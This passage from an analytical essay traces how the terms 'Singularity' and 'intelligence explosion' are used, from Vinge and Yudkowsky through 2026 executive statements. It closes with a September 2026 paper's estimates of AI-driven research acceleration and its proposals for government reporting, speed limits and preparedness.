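Fission has a sharp threshold between a reaction that grows and one that dies out. Yudkowsky applies this idea to AI, where growth requires each improvement to trigger "an average of >1.000 further improvements of similar magnitude". The phrase "of similar magnitude" matters most because improvements, unlike neutrons, are not interchangeable. A thousand small repairs to a program may be worth less than one better learning method, and the next repair may be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that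 the strength of the feedback in AI needn't stay constant. It could rise above the threshold for a year and then fall back, producing what they call a growth spurt, which the bomb analogy does not suggest.

The word "explosion" also suggests great speed, but crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee it. In a nuclear bomb, each generation of neutrons produces the next in about a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 doublings take less than a microsecond. A leading AI model takes about three months to train. If capability doubled with each new model, 80 doublings would take twenty years. That is fast by historical standards, but several elections would take place in that time.

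Like the black hole, the chain reaction is a flawed metaphor because the material involved cannot choose what happens. It does allow for control, since engineers safely run chain reactions every day by using control rods to hold them close to the threshold. But it also suggests that the effects of a better model would spread immediately, as they do in an explosion, which may not be true. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even a rapid explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because firms have to reorganise their work and governments have to learn what the systems can do.

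### How the word left AI research and came back

Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term "Singularity", although Ulam had used it in his 1958 tribute to von Neumann. For a time the term was respectable enough for organizations to use in their names. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit.

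The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason: Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, had acquired the Singularity Summit the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations. Staff and supporters still had "positive associations" with the old name, so the announcement doesn't support reading the change as a rejection of the Singularity. The institute may also have had a wider motive. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded "partisan", and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

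"Singularity" has become a less precise term on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. Editors of its wiki have at different times defined the Singularity as the point where self-improving AI becomes dramatically more intelligent than humans, and described the term as having several meanings, the mildest being a period of rapid change. In one version of the page, they add that the site mostly focuses on the intelligence explosion. Alignment researchers have since largely dropped "Singularity".

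Company heads then picked it up, and Altman's essay was the main early example. The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, reads the word "gentle" in the essay's title as persuasion, meant to make superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. Mowshowitz objects more strongly in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that Altman is trying to convince readers everything will be fine when the default is for things to go badly.

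The essay also contains the contradiction that Yudkowsky described in 2007. Altman writes that progress is "one smooth curve", which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential looks this way, and his claim is the strong form of accelerating change. But a few paragraphs earlier, he imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a month, after which the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". That would be a 120-fold speed-up, which is inconsistent with a smooth curve.

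Usage became looser in 2026:

| Month | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Musk | "We have entered the technological singularity" |
| February | Musk | A social network for AI agents is the beginning of the singularity |
| May | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" |
| July | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| December | Altman | Humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" |

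The February remark comes from Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, and the December one from Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Altman placed humanity past the event horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and just short of it in December. The comparison with prophecy is fairest here, because he tied none of these statements to anything measurable, so nobody could say which was wrong.

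Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that his team had debated the line before he closed Google's annual developer event with it, and that to him the singularity "means the era that we're in". That definition makes the claim true whatever happens. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. His term usefully names a curve, although growth would stop following an exponential in an intelligence explosion.

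The AI critic Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives has said what they mean by the term, and considers several possible meanings. People can still switch the systems off, they haven't merged with AI through brain implants, and AI hasn't produced an age of abundance. He doubts that later generations will ever call any single moment the Singularity. His list is effective because "we are in the singularity" is false under most of the established definitions, though a defender could still justify the claim by choosing the loosest one.

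Journalists have merged the two ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, though none of the Altman remarks it quotes mention self-improvement. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, had read Altman's event horizon the same way, but Altman's essay claimed only a "larval version" of self-improvement. Such reporting turns a vague remark about history into a specific technical claim, which readers may take to be already established.

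In a December interview, Altman said he wasn't very confident that companies could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong for people, and that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it went. He also wanted governments to stop AI from getting too far ahead of human intelligence, so that people could still understand and forecast what was coming. That would be a policy of staying short of Vinge's horizon, the point beyond which people can't predict the future. If governments can keep the future predictable by holding AI back, then crossing the horizon is a choice, and the comparison with a black hole fails at its most important point.

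### Competing meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Using "intelligence explosion" instead of "Singularity" still causes confusion, because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time", and treat self-sustaining acceleration as something separate. Davidson and colleagues apply it to any feedback loop that makes AI progress "very fast". In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

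These definitions give different results in some cases. If AI progress became ten times as fast for two years and then levelled off, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not. The power-law model with an exponent of 1.1 and initial growth of 10 per cent a year reaches infinity after a century, so it meets the infinite definition. But its growth rate only doubles, to 20 per cent, in the first fifty years, and few people living through those years would call them explosive.

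The difference has already caused a mismatch between two papers. Chan and colleagues write that gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, citing Cunningham and colleagues. But Cunningham and colleagues calculated the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which by their definitions can happen without an explosion. A reader who combined the two papers could easily conclude that AI is nearing the point where it starts growing toward infinity, which neither group claims.

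The infinite definition is precise and suits a paper about equations. It is a poor choice for public debate because a minimum generation time is enough to rule out infinity. Under this definition, someone could truthfully say that an intelligence explosion is impossible even in a year when AI made a decade's worth of progress.

### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*), so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

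Their claim does not require infinite growth because it concerns a limited increase in the speed of progress. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return held steady and no other bottleneck appeared. The claim would still be correct if the return fell below 1 after that speedup.

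The year-and-a-half figure depends heavily on how much progress speeds up when automation is complete. In the earlier example, λ is 0.6 and software efficiency starts out tripling every year. With no sudden jump in speed, a tenfold acceleration takes about three years if the return is 1.9 and about eight if it is 1.2. If full automation first makes progress four times as fast, as ten times the research effort would, those times shrink to about six months and sixteen months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

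They ask governments to prepare in three ways, most immediately by gathering information. AI companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. They would also report incidents involving AI systems they use internally. Governments could place independent auditors inside some companies, much as American regulators keep inspectors at nuclear power stations.

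A second group of measures would slow or steer the process. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, which the research organisation GovAI calls a "speed limit" in its summary of the paper. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, require companies to run some automated research on isolated networks, and develop tools to check whether rival countries are keeping an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

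The remaining measures would help society cope: emergency plans for mass job losses or loss of control, medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards that keep a government's own AI within the law. The paper recommends putting all of this in place beforehand, since an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

None of these requests depends on how high AI capability eventually goes. A speed limit makes sense if progress might become ten times as fast, whether or not it later levels off. The reporting would be useful even if progress never sped up, because it would show that it hadn't. The requests are therefore much easier to defend than Good's or Vinge's claims, since defending them requires showing only that the risk is large enough to justify preparing.

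In places, the language was still stronger than the argument supported. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the pioneers and executives as saying that self-improving AI "will" create an explosion, and only later noted that they consider it far from certain. Their own closing line, that once an explosion begins "the window for action may close", also gets some of its urgency from the image of a bomb. On their central estimate, the acceleration would build up over about eighteen months. That is long enough for a government to notice and use powers it already had, but probably too short to design those powers, pass them into law and hire people who know how to use them.
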